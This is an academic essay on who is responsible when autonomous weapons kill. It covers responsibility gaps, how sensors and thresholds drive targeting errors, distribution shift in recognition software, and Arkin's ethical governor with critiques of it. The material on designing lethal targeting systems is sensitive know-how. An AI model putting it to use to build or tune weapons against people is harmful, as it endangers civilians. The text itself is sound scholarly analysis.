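Johnson thinks that Matthias and Sparrow misunderstand how technology develops. As Johnson describes their view, each technical advance leads to the next until engineers inevitably build machines that are useful, fully autonomous and impossible to understand. Decades of research on the history and sociology of technology provide evidence against this view. Funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all push a new technology in different directions, and the design that is eventually adopted looks inevitable only in hindsight. Even what will be technically possible in ten years depends on which research people fund now.

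Johnson cites a 2012 Department of Defense publication as evidence that robots could develop in more than one direction. It suggested that the military would concentrate less on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. She also quotes researchers who wrote in 2011 that they no longer saw greater independence as the main problem and wanted machines capable of sophisticated joint work with people. This evidence is old and reveals little about which direction armies have taken since, but Johnson only needs to show that they had a choice.

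She argues from this that a responsibility gap would require two separate decisions. People would have to build, release and accept a machine they could neither understand nor control. They would also have to accept an arrangement in which no human is responsible for what it does. The first decision does not commit anyone to the second. A defence ministry could field a battery with unpredictable software and still require the officer who switches it on to justify every launch before a board.

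Johnson uses "responsibility" here to mean accountability. Following Mark Bovens, she stresses that people are always accountable to some forum, such as a court, a profession or the public, which can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. A machine's complexity affects which accountability arrangements would be sensible, but does not dictate one. In future, people might hold manufacturers accountable, hold several parties accountable for their separate contributions, expect robots to explain their actions, or hold no one accountable at all. Johnson favours human responsibility because it keeps pressure on developers to make safe and reliable machines.

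She therefore stops short of claiming that there can be no gap. She concedes that people might accept robots whose behaviour no one understands. If they do, she says, it will be because some of those involved pushed for this and persuaded the others.

Sparrow could agree with nearly all of this. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, which would be pointless advice if they had no choice. Johnson worries that talk of a responsibility gap makes people comfortable with the idea, but Sparrow raises the gap as a reason to reject the weapons. Her complaint about inevitability works better against Matthias, who treats learning machines as indispensable. The complaint about black boxes works well against Sparrow but not against Matthias.

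Johnson also moves quickly from accountability to responsibility in general. A ministry can decide who must appear before a board, but its decision can't make someone deserve blame, as the case of a leader who signs a blank check showed.

### Practices that blame or excuse the wrong people

If people negotiate who is responsible, the powerful may shift responsibility onto someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Elish argues that the media and the public tend to blame accidents on the nearest human operator, even one who had little or no control over the system, when they should look at the technology or at people higher up. The operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. A navy might have an established practice of holding drone operators responsible for bad landings, but the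 practice would still be unfair to an operator whose screen didn't show the wind.

A practice can also excuse people too easily. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that calling accidental killings of civilians in US drone campaigns "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved, partly because practices within the military distort what its members know. An officer may sincerely believe she is attacking a fighter because her organization has kept her badly informed, but that belief is a poor excuse if she helped to maintain those practices.

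Both criticisms assume that there is a fact about who deserves blame and that a practice can assign blame wrongly. They therefore depend on a distinction between being responsible and being considered responsible. Noorman combines the two in writing that negotiations determine whether people "are and will be considered" responsible. If negotiation settled who really is responsible, a navy that agreed to blame its operators could not be making a mistake. If it settles only whom people *consider* responsible, mistakes are possible, but negotiation alone can't close a gap in deserved blame.

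One way to answer both criticisms is to combine practices with design, so that the person a practice holds responsible meets the control and knowledge conditions. The navy can show the wind on the operator's screen, give her fewer aircraft to watch, and only then hold her responsible for the landing. Johnson and Noorman make a similar point when they write that society has to create the right conditions for people to be responsible. On this reading, negotiation is a way to make blame fair, and a practice without the redesign remains open to Elish's criticism.

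### From the decision to deploy to a particular death

Suppose a commander deploys a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour, and it kills a medic. Johnson can say the commander is accountable for deploying the weapon. Sparrow would answer that this doesn't make her responsible for the medic's death, because her orders influenced what the weapon did without determining it. Matthias similarly separates the fault of selling lifts without a warning from responsibility for what the lifts do.

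Some writers deny that people lose responsibility when they delegate. Johnson and Noorman's Technology and Society article quotes Mamdani and Pitt, who say that the owner of a software agent need not approve its every action but "assumes responsibility for all possible behavior" while it acts for her. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* takes its motto from Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony on radiation safety, in which he said that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. These are good rules for an organization to adopt, but they only state the conclusion that Sparrow disputes.

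An example from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a reason to accept it. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may have been unable to control the car, but he chose earlier to drink too much. If he kills someone, we blame him for the death as well as for the drinking, plausibly because the risk of such deaths is what makes drunk driving wrong. By the same reasoning, if deploying the weapon was wrong because it might kill people like the medic, the commander is to blame for the medic's death. If the risk was justified, she may not be to blame for either the deployment or the death, but she still owes an account of both.

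Sparrow might add the case of a second commander who takes the same risk but whose weapon kills no one. If both commanders deserve equal blame, then the first deserves none for the death itself. Philosophers disagree about such cases, which they call moral luck. But the same puzzle arises when one of two equally drunk drivers kills someone and the other gets home safely, and people don't conclude from it that cars create a responsibility gap.

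### Many people with small parts

Many people help make a robot's autonomy, and each may have done too little to deserve blame for a death. The encyclopedia describes Luciano Floridi's view that several people's actions can each be morally neutral but together cause serious harm. It also cites the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in late 2018 and early 2019, in which investigators found design errors, human errors, poor training and problems of organizational culture.

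Johnson replies that each person is accountable for her own contribution. After an accident we can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear, and whether the users followed them. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia also discusses, adds that others can still be accountable after we find one culprit, whereas the search for who is liable often stops once someone has paid. She thinks people too readily excuse failures on the grounds that many people were involved or that software always has bugs.

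This answers people who try to escape blame by pointing to how many others were involved. Someone who plays a small part in causing a death can also be seriously at fault, as when an inspector signs a safety certificate without reading it. But Floridi's case is harder, because everyone in it can justify what they did. For example, the designers of the air-defence battery might make its target profile broad because they expect the crew to check each track, while the instructors teach the crew to trust the computer because they expect the designers to have made the profile narrow. The battery might then shoot down an airliner even though each group acted reasonably given what it believed about the other.

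Floridi suggests starting from the harm and correcting whoever contributed to it, whatever they intended. That may prevent the next accident, but it helps little in deciding who is to blame for this one. The idea of a sociotechnical system is more useful for that. Johnson and Noorman mention a set of rules, drawn up by a group under Keith Miller, by which people can deploy a computing system responsibly only if they take into account the sociotechnical system around it. By that standard, whoever approved the battery for service should have compared the designers' assumptions with the instructors'. If nobody had that job, the person who organized the programme should have given it to someone. The deaths may still be no one's fault if they resulted from a mismatch that no reasonable check would have found.

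### Competition between armies

Johnson's argument depends on people having been able to choose differently, and competition may seem to take that choice away. *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon*, from the website of the Washington think tank CSBA, predicts that budget cuts, new technology and rivalry for air superiority will push the American military to deploy large numbers of advanced robotic weapons. It calls robotic autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable", citing a finding that personnel costs consume half the defence budget. If so, a general who fields an unpredictable weapon can say that her successor or her enemy would have done it anyway.

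Johnson would say that budgets and rivalries are made up of human decisions. This is true, but people's decisions can combine to produce something nobody chose, as drivers' decisions do in a traffic jam.

A better reply is that competition leaves many decisions open. It may force an army to field some kind of robot, but it seldom determines what the operator sees on her screen, how long engineers test the robot, or whether the robot records what it does. The financial pressure may also be weaker than it looks if, as Armed Forces Journal claims, unmanned systems don't reduce the need for people. Duress excuses only those who have no reasonable alternative. A government that fears defeat might claim that it fielded a weapon quickly under duress, but that claim would be weak if it had rejected a rival's offer to limit such weapons on both sides.

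According to Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, Johnson expects existing systems of liability, insurance and public criticism to make people take responsibility for their robots. That is reasonable for cars, because victims can sue the manufacturer and buyers can choose another brand. A weapon's victims are often foreigners who cannot vote in the country that used it and would struggle to sue there, and secrecy may keep the facts from everyone else. An army under pressure from its rivals would therefore face much less pressure to take responsibility for its robots, unless its own government or other states deliberately applied it.

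## Sensing: what the weapon can tell apart

A landmine that senses only pressure cannot distinguish soldiers from farmers, whatever weight sets it off. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, describes a common kind of anti-personnel mine that explodes when more than 10 kilograms press on it. Its makers intend it for enemy soldiers, but farmers, children and cattle can set it off too. Anti-vehicle mines use a higher threshold, such as 150 kilograms, which spares most people on foot but not a farmer on a tractor.

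The air-defence battery goes through more steps between a radar echo and a target. It detects an object, may combine the radar's readings with those of other sensors, classifies the object, and compares the result with the target profile. At each step, people decide which differences between objects will affect what the battery does.

### Three kinds of sensor

Engineers choose the sensor to meet military officials' written requirements, usually years before anyone fires the weapon. The international lawyer Sari (2026) compares two Israeli weapons with very different sensors in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. One is the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area its operators have chosen and detects radar transmissions. It compares each signal with a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars and dives onto the transmitter if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting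 before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

The people who compile the library decide which radars the Harpy will attack. But its seeker detects only transmissions, so it can't detect a clinic next to the radar or a white flag waved by the radar's crew.

Some anti-armour weapons respond instead to the shape of a heat source. A running engine warms a civilian lorry as well as a tank, and a tank that has stood in the cold all night may hardly show up. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines thermal crossover, a related problem in which an object and its background give off about the same amount of heat.

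Sound can identify a target more specifically. Article 36 suggests that if a weapon were programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, few other objects would trigger it. But the weapon could not detect from propeller noise alone that a ship's captain had decided to surrender.

Sari's other example, the SPICE-250, is a guided bomb with a camera and software trained on examples to recognize types of target. In normal use, the operator assigns it a particular target before release. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery and chooses among those it finds.

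A camera records much more than a radar receiver, including markings and people nearby, although it can fail in darkness or fog. But it is harder to know which parts of the picture the software relies on. The Harpy identifies a hostile radar by the same transmissions that make it a target. A camera's software uses learned features, perhaps a certain outline, as proxies for what matters legally. Sari points out that the software's reliability therefore depends on how closely those features match the legal category of targets.

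### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Someone also has to decide how strong a signal must be before the weapon treats it as a possible target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on recognizing objects in radar images taken from aircraft and satellites. It describes a classic system that first discards obvious background, then separates real targets from natural clutter, and finally identifies each target's type. If the first stage discards a target, the later stages cannot recognize it.

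Many radar systems adjust their detection threshold to the local background to keep the rate of false alarms constant. Waves in rough water reflect strongly and raise the threshold, so the system may miss a small boat that it would have detected on a calm day.

In an invented example, the air-defence battery follows 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile missiles and 980 are harmless aircraft or birds. With a loose threshold, it flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. With a strict threshold, it flags 80 per cent of the hostile tracks and 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones.

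| Setting | Hostile tracks flagged | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 19 | 1 | about 20 | about half |
| Strict | 16 | 4 | about 2 | about one in nine |

Half of the loose setting's alarms are wrong, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless tracks far outnumber hostile ones. In general, if a fraction *p* of the tracks is hostile, and the battery flags a fraction *d* of the hostile tracks and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

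Changing from the loose setting to the strict one spares about 18 harmless tracks and lets three more missiles through. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between these errors before any engagement. Engineers can calculate the errors at each setting, but which setting is better also depends on what a missed missile would hit, how many of the harmless tracks are airliners rather than birds, and whether the launcher fires at every alarm. The buyer may be able to reduce both kinds of error by paying for a better radar.

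The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but Sari shows that states disagree about how certain attackers must be. Norway's military manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. An alarm has a 49 per cent chance of being correct on the loose setting and an 89 per cent chance on the strict one, so a battery that fired on alarms alone would narrowly fail the Norwegian test on the loose setting.

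Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage of the attack and the danger of a mistake. This is sensible, but it makes a single factory setting hard to justify, because the manufacturer can't know whether the battery will protect a ship in mid-ocean or stand beside a busy airport.

The location also affects how much the crew can trust an alarm. Suppose the commander moves the battery to a quieter sector, where only 2 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile. On the loose setting, the battery will flag about 2 hostile tracks and 20 harmless ones per 1,000, so more than nine in ten alarms will be wrong, although nobody has changed the radar or the threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, where the mix of categories changes but the objects in each category look the same. The manufacturer could measure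 both error rates correctly and still not know how often alarms would be wrong in the new sector. The commander can estimate that better, if someone has told her the error rates.

### Combining sensors

Using more than one sensor can reduce errors. According to Sari, just before an attack NATO forces confirm the target's identity through means such as visual recognition, receivers that pick up enemy transmissions, and equipment that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as friendly.

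Designers must then choose a rule for combining the results. Suppose the battery has two sensors, each as accurate as the radar on its loose setting, and their errors are independent. If both must flag a track before the battery raises an alarm, it will catch 18 of the 20 missiles and usually flag no harmless tracks. If either is enough, it will catch nearly all the missiles but flag about 39 harmless tracks.

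Different sensors' errors are rarely independent. Heavy rain can interfere with a camera and an infrared sensor at the same time. A civilian lorry of the same model as an army lorry will look similar on camera and give off similar heat. A second sensor therefore helps least when the harmless object physically resembles the target.

Designers also have to decide how the system should interpret a missing reply. Neither an enemy aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder will send the friendly reply. If the system treats silence as evidence of hostility, it can't use that evidence to tell the two apart.

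### From a classification to a target profile

Classification assigns the object to a type, and engineers decide which types are available. If they include tanks, artillery and lorries but not ambulances, the software may classify an ambulance as a lorry. They could add an "unknown" type, but would still have to decide how poor a match must be before the software labels an object unknown. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal, as when an American Patriot battery misclassified a British aircraft as a missile in 2003.

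The weapon then compares the object with its target profile. Article 36 describes a trade-off in how broad to make the profile. A narrow profile may fail to match a real target whose readings differ slightly from those the designers expected. A broad one will match more objects that nobody meant to attack, so the commander has to be stricter about where she uses the weapon. If the profile is "heat from a vehicle engine", for instance, she can't responsibly use the weapon on a road where civilians also drive.

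Some people have proposed adding exceptions to the profile, so that a weapon would attack a vehicle's heat source unless it also detected a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that the law already presumes people and objects to be civilian, whereas a list of exceptions protects only those that the sensors can recognize. Civilians would then bear the burden of identifying themselves. The objection is sound if commanders treat the exceptions as a reason to use cruder profiles. But if the profile and the restrictions on its use stay the same, an extra check that can only stop attacks should save some lives.

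### What a matching profile leaves out

Even if the weapon measures and classifies everything correctly, it may attack someone whom the law protects. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a weapon designed to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A better camera would not necessarily help, because the trucks may differ only in who is using them and for what.

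The same truck's status can also change. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry troops to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it that way. An officer could correctly judge a truck to be a lawful target when she launches the weapon, but it could be full of refugees by the time the weapon finds it.

A sensor may be able to detect signs of surrender, but the ICRC notes that a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may produce readings similar to those of one who is preparing to shoot. States also don't agree on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie still, or move in ways that a programmer did not anticipate.

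The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The legal status of these objects is more stable, and their profiles are less likely to match something civilian. For example, a submarine's sonar signature is fairly easy to distinguish from a merchant ship's.

A pilot who drops a bomb from several kilometres up can't see a raised hand either, so poor perception is not unique to autonomous weapons. But the pilot attacks a particular place at a particular time, and can ask beforehand who is there. The user of an autonomous weapon has to answer that question for every place it might strike while it is active.

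### Recognition outside test conditions

So far the error rates have stayed the same wherever the battery was. In practice, recognition software often makes more mistakes when conditions differ from those in which engineers trained and tested it. Zhou and colleagues report that systems now do so well on MSTAR, a widely used set of radar images of vehicles from the 1990s, that the test has little room left to show improvement. Yet software trained under standard conditions often performs worse when the radar looks down at a different angle, the vehicle has a different configuration, or the sensor changes. Even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. The software may also have learned patterns that hold only within one collection of images.

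Camouflage causes a narrower problem in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which uses photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and other coverings. Most of the pictures are close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles are generally easy to see, but the camouflage hides the details that distinguish similar types. If both armies' tanks were in the area and the target profile covered only one army's, the weapon could attack the wrong ones. Suitable pictures are also scarce. The study covers 15 types of vehicle, but the researchers could find camouflaged examples of only seven.

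Small objects and bad weather also make detection difficult. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that drone-detection software missed fewer real drones and raised fewer false alarms after being given artificial images of different seasons and weather. Most of the remaining failures came from limited resolution. Examining the picture in separate tiles made small drones easier to find, but it used more computing power and made the software less accurate on large objects. Designers therefore have to decide whether to prioritize detecting small drones or large ones.

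*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found that some detectors scored lower because the boxes they drew around vehicles left out the gun barrel. The software had been trained on civilian pictures without tanks, so it had not learned to include barrels. The study suggests that this error hardly matters to a soldier who only needs to know that a vehicle is there.

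*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* explains that examples may be missing from the data because they are too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. All three reasons apply to combat. An enemy will also try to use decoys, jamming or false signals to create conditions that the engineers did not test.

The crew may not notice when the detector's performance declines. During operations, nobody has correct answers to check its results against, so engineers may estimate its performance from its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one family of such methods tends to overestimate performance when conditions change. A display based on these methods could reassure an officer just when she ought to switch the battery off. The paper proposes comparing the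 pattern of outputs with the mix of categories in the training data, which gives better estimates. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise recommends monitoring software after deployment for signs that its surroundings have changed.

Much of this research uses public or civilian images, and armed forces may have better data, so it doesn't establish how often any particular weapon will fail. But it gives a ministry good reason to doubt that a high score in one set of conditions will carry over to another.

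### Who could have foreseen the mistake

The knowledge needed to predict a mistake is usually divided between the weapon's engineers and the commander who uses it. The engineers know the software's training examples and error rates, but not where an army will use it. The commander knows that refugees are on the road, but she may not know that their trucks fit the weapon's target profile. If the weapon kills the refugees, both can truthfully say they didn't know enough to foresee it.

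A commander relies on testers to tell her what a weapon will attack. Article 36 argues that it would be wrong to test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell her that it attacks only armoured vehicles. If testers do this and she has no reason to doubt them, they are more to blame than she is when the weapon hits a bus. If they tell her that any warm engine will trigger the weapon, she can foresee the danger to the bus without knowing the sensor's exact settings, and she has to keep it away from civilian traffic.

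She also can't avoid responsibility by not finding out what else could set the weapon off. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon without knowing this is an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids, and that she has to assess every possible strike before she switches the weapon on. Sari disagrees, arguing that no one can finish verifying a target until the weapon has picked it out. On either view, when she launches the weapon, she can know only which kinds of object fit the profile and which of them are likely to be in the area.

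Testers can also look for mistakes before the weapon is used in combat. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) searches for systematic errors in classifying military vehicles, using pictures that include snow, rain and camouflage. A ministry that expects to fight in snow but never runs such a test can't plead ignorance if its weapon fails in snow. Test results may not hold, however, if the software changes afterward.

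Some mistakes will still surprise everyone. Article 36 warns that when software has learned to recognize targets from examples, an object it misidentifies as a target may look nothing like one to a human. Perhaps no one could have predicted that a particular greenhouse would match the profile for a missile launcher, but the engineers could know that their software sometimes makes inexplicable matches, and they could tell the commander. If she then sends the weapon over a town, she knowingly exposes the people there to such an error, even though she could not have guessed which building the weapon would strike.

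## Decision rules: who can foresee what the weapon will do

Once the sensors classify an object, a rule turns the result into an action. Whether an engineer writes that rule or training produces it in software affects what anyone can know about the weapon before it fires.

In a hypothetical example, an automatic gun guards a military post at the end of a country road. At dusk, a van turns off the main road and heads for the gate at 50 kilometres an hour without sending a signal that identifies it as friendly. The driver is a plumber who has taken a wrong turn. The gun's sensors measure the van's speed and distance correctly, and its classifier estimates a 60 per cent chance of an attack. The army's choice among four designs for the gun determines whether the plumber survives.

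### Fixed rules

The simplest design is a list of if-then rules. An officer might ask for a gun that fires at any vehicle that comes within 200 metres at more than 40 kilometres an hour, gives no friendly signal and has ignored a flashing light for five seconds. A programmer turns these conditions into code, and the gun then fires at any vehicle that meets them, even if the driver is a civilian who didn't notice the light.

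Testers can check such a rule thoroughly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard methods. Testers can group inputs that should produce the same behaviour and try one from each group, or they can focus on inputs near the boundaries between groups. For the gun, the second method would mean trying vehicles at 39 and 41 kilometres an hour. After a shooting, investigators can check the log to see which conditions the van met.

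The officer and the programmer could have known that the gun would shoot drivers who missed the light, even though they couldn't have known that this plumber would be one of them. They could also have asked how many drivers miss such lights.

### Planning with a model

Engineers can instead give the gun a model of its surroundings. The software uses the model to predict the results of several actions and chooses the one with the best score. Suppose it can wait, raise a steel barrier or fire. The engineers count a successful attack and the death of an innocent driver as equally bad, at 100 points each. The barrier stops four attackers in five, and raising it costs 5 points because it may damage a harmless vehicle. Firing always stops the van. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected costs are:

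| Action | Expected cost | Cost when *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100*p* | 60 |
| Raise the barrier | 20*p* + 5 | 17 |
| Fire | 100(1 − *p*) | 40 |

The gun raises the barrier, and the plumber lives. But if a mechanic had taken the barrier out of service that afternoon and recorded this in the model, firing would have the lowest expected loss, and the gun would shoot the plumber. The gun fires only when the chance of an attack is above 79 per cent if the barrier works, or above 50 per cent if it doesn't. Nobody wrote a rule about shooting vans when the barrier is out of service, and engineers who tested the gun only with a working barrier might be surprised.

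The shot could still be explained afterwards if the gun saved its scores. An inquiry could then ask whoever decided how much each possible error should count why a 60 per cent chance of an attack was enough to kill someone.

### A policy learned in training and then frozen

In the third design, engineers build a simulated post and let software try actions against many thousands of simulated vehicles. They reward it for stopping attackers and penalize it for shooting harmless drivers. After each round, a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actions that earned high rewards more likely. When the results are good enough, the engineers freeze the weights and install the software. The software now has a policy, a rule linking sensor readings to actions, that nobody wrote or can work out by reading the weights.

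Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained software to fly fighter jets in one simulated environment and then transferred it to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, where people can fight against it. They propose using this setup to train pilots and explore tactics. It could also help testers see how the software reacts to opponents its designers did not simulate.

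People choose the rewards and simulated traffic used to train the gun's policy, and which trained version to install. If that traffic includes no lost drivers, the policy may respond to the plumber as it would to an attacker.

Testers can run the frozen policy on thousands of approaches and count its mistakes. If it makes no mistakes in *n* trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. So if it doesn't shoot at any of 3,000 harmless vehicles in the test, it will probably shoot at fewer than 1 in 1,000 in use, provided the real traffic resembles the test traffic.

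Explaining a particular shot is harder. Investigators can feed the saved sensor data into an identical copy of the system and change one thing at a time. If the copy holds fire when the van is changed to blue, they know that the van's color affected the decision to fire, without having to interpret the model's weights.

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) makes a related comparison between the average reward for the actions that a simulated jet's software chose and the average reward for the alternatives, over 1,000 test episodes. Slowing down, for example, tended to earn less. These averages help explain why training led the software to favour some actions, but they can't explain why it fired on a particular occasion.

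### A policy that keeps changing in use

The engineers could also let the gun keep learning at the post, adjusting its weights as guards report whether each vehicle was harmless. Suppose a white van attacks on Tuesday, and the gun becomes quicker to fire at white vans. On Thursday it shoots a plumber in a white van whom it would have let drive up to the gate on Monday. The tests before delivery covered a policy that the gun no longer uses, and an inquiry can reproduce the decision to fire only if the gun saved a copy of its weights at the time.

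The gun's mistakes may also corrupt the data it learns from. Guards can question a driver the gun did not fire on, but they may find little evidence in a burnt-out van. If they record destroyed vehicles as attackers by default, the gun will learn from its mistaken shootings as if they were correct.

Freezing the weights does not prevent all such changes. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps and may keep a memory of earlier work. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next and passes on its earlier inferences mixed with its observations, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

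The gun could have the same problem if its weights were frozen but it kept a record of Tuesday's attack. Richard and colleagues infer most of these difficulties from how agentic systems work, without testing any, and they exclude systems based on fixed rules or classical machine learning. Still, an army that checks only whether the weights have changed may miss a change in what the gun will do.

### How designers lose control, according to Matthias

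Matthias, who argued that no one is responsible for some of the harm learning machines cause, describes a gradual change in the programmer's role, from "coder to creator of software organisms". He begins with symbolic systems, which store facts and rules in readable form and derive conclusions from them. The programmer no longer controls the order in which the program applies the rules, but Matthias doesn't think this is a big problem, because the programmer can still read and correct them.

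A neural network spreads what it has learned across the strengths of its connections, so nobody can look it up. Designers have to infer it by trying test patterns, and they can't see what the network has failed to learn.

Matthias thinks reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and error, takes away more control because the machine keeps learning while it is working. The designer cannot fully check what the machine has learned, because that keeps changing.

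Genetic algorithms start with many random solutions, discard the bad ones and recombine the good ones. To find a way through a maze, a program might evolve a sequence of symbols for left and right turns. The designer still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, the same process evolves the program itself, and Matthias says the designer then loses even this minimal control. Finally, autonomous agents, among which he includes missile targeting systems, operate out of their creator's sight, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

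These are different kinds of loss, and only some of them support Matthias's argument, which requires a machine that changes its own rules in use. A landmine also acts out of its maker's sight, but it doesn't change its rules. Engineers can test an evolved program like any other once they have installed it and stopped the evolution. Of the four guns, only the one that learns at the post meets the requirement.

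### Surprising shots and known error rates

Matthias could reply that the designer of a frozen network still cannot predict particular outputs. We can test this reply on one of his own examples, a neural network that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also means it raises more false alarms. Matthias thinks that when it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, because she did her best and the machine's limitations were known.

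He is probably right to excuse her, but not because she lost control of the machine. She knowingly accepted more false alarms than missed cancers because a missed cancer is worse. If she had made the opposite choice to save money on follow-up tests, we would blame her for the missed cancers, even though she couldn't have predicted which patients would have them.

The same goes for the frozen gun. If its developers know that it shoots one lost driver in 500 and hide this from the army, being unable to predict the plumber's death does not excuse them.

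### Unpredictable, opaque and adaptive

People often confuse three complaints about weapons that use machine learning. A weapon is unpredictable if people cannot tell beforehand what it will do, opaque if they cannot understand why it does it, and adaptive if its decision rule changes during use. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) separates the first two by asking whether a military AI system does what people expect and whether it does so for reasons they can understand.

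A frozen policy can be opaque but fairly predictable. Testers may find that it holds fire for every vehicle that sends a friendly signal, without knowing how the weights produce this result. Anyone can read the planner's costs, but the effect of a broken barrier may still surprise them. Several simple programs working together can also be hard to predict. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, the Royal Air Force officer Guy Edwards compares such a combination to a committee whose members have different information or priorities.

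An adaptive machine may be predictable in the respects that matter. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) imagines a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and adjusts the temperature of his office to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control even if he could set it only in the morning, and that he failed his colleague by not thinking ahead. Similarly, he thinks people can control a weapon that they cannot supervise after launch if they limit its use and targets beforehand.

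This argument is convincing for a machine that can only heat or cool a room to suit one person. It would also apply to a gun that learned to correct its aim for the wind. But if the gun learns what an attacker looks like, its settings on one day are a much weaker guide to whom it will shoot a few days later.

Unpredictability makes it harder to meet the knowledge condition before a shot. Opacity mainly makes it harder to account for the shot afterwards, but also to predict what the weapon will do in untested conditions. Adaptation makes test results go out of date. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of distinguishing lawful targets, if nobody can explain its outcome. An unexplainable process could still distinguish targets very accurately, but the evidence for its accuracy would have to come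 from tests.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building the laws of war into the weapon's decision process. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin and Briggs, 2010) describes four parts of this design. An ethical governor suppresses impermissible attacks that the rest of the robot proposes. Ethical behaviour control applies the constraints earlier, as the robot forms those proposals. An ethical adapter changes the robot's behaviour after it does something wrong, using functions modelled on emotion. A responsibility advisor tells operators about their responsibility for deploying the robot.

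Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor. It considers a shot only if someone has authorized lethal force and assumed responsibility, and military necessity exists. It then permits the shot only if:

1. the robot has identified the target with at least the certainty that people set for the mission;
2. no active prohibition applies, whether from the laws of war or from the mission's rules of engagement;
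3. at least one active rule requires the attack; and
4. some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians and buildings within the limit for a target of that importance.

If any of these conditions fails, the robot doesn't fire. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected cultural property, including the cemetery. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings but might still kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the strike because the researchers had filled in a table that allowed limited civilian harm for targets of that importance.

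The governor depends on having the right information, including where the hospital is and whether a soldier has surrendered. Arkin's team openly assumed that robots would be able to tell combatants from civilians and attach a reliable measure of certainty to the result. If the gun at the post wrongly classified the plumber as an attacker with 90 per cent certainty, and the threshold was 80 per cent, the governor would accept the classification. But even if the classifier was opaque, an inquiry could see which conditions the shot had met and ask who chose the threshold.

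### Objections to the governor

Arkin took the word "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the comparison dangerously misleading, partly because it ignores a clash of interests. A factory owner wants her engine to run at a safe speed, but an army may want its robot to fire just when the governor blocks it. The prototype's design lets operators override constraints, so the army could make the robot fire anyway.

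Matthias also objects that Arkin confuses laws and rules of engagement with moral rules, and leaves out conscience and dissent. A soldier may refuse an order that breaks no written rule, but the governor can refuse only on grounds that someone has programmed. He also worries that experiments with such robots would settle ethical questions about war, such as how much civilian harm the table should allow, without public scrutiny.

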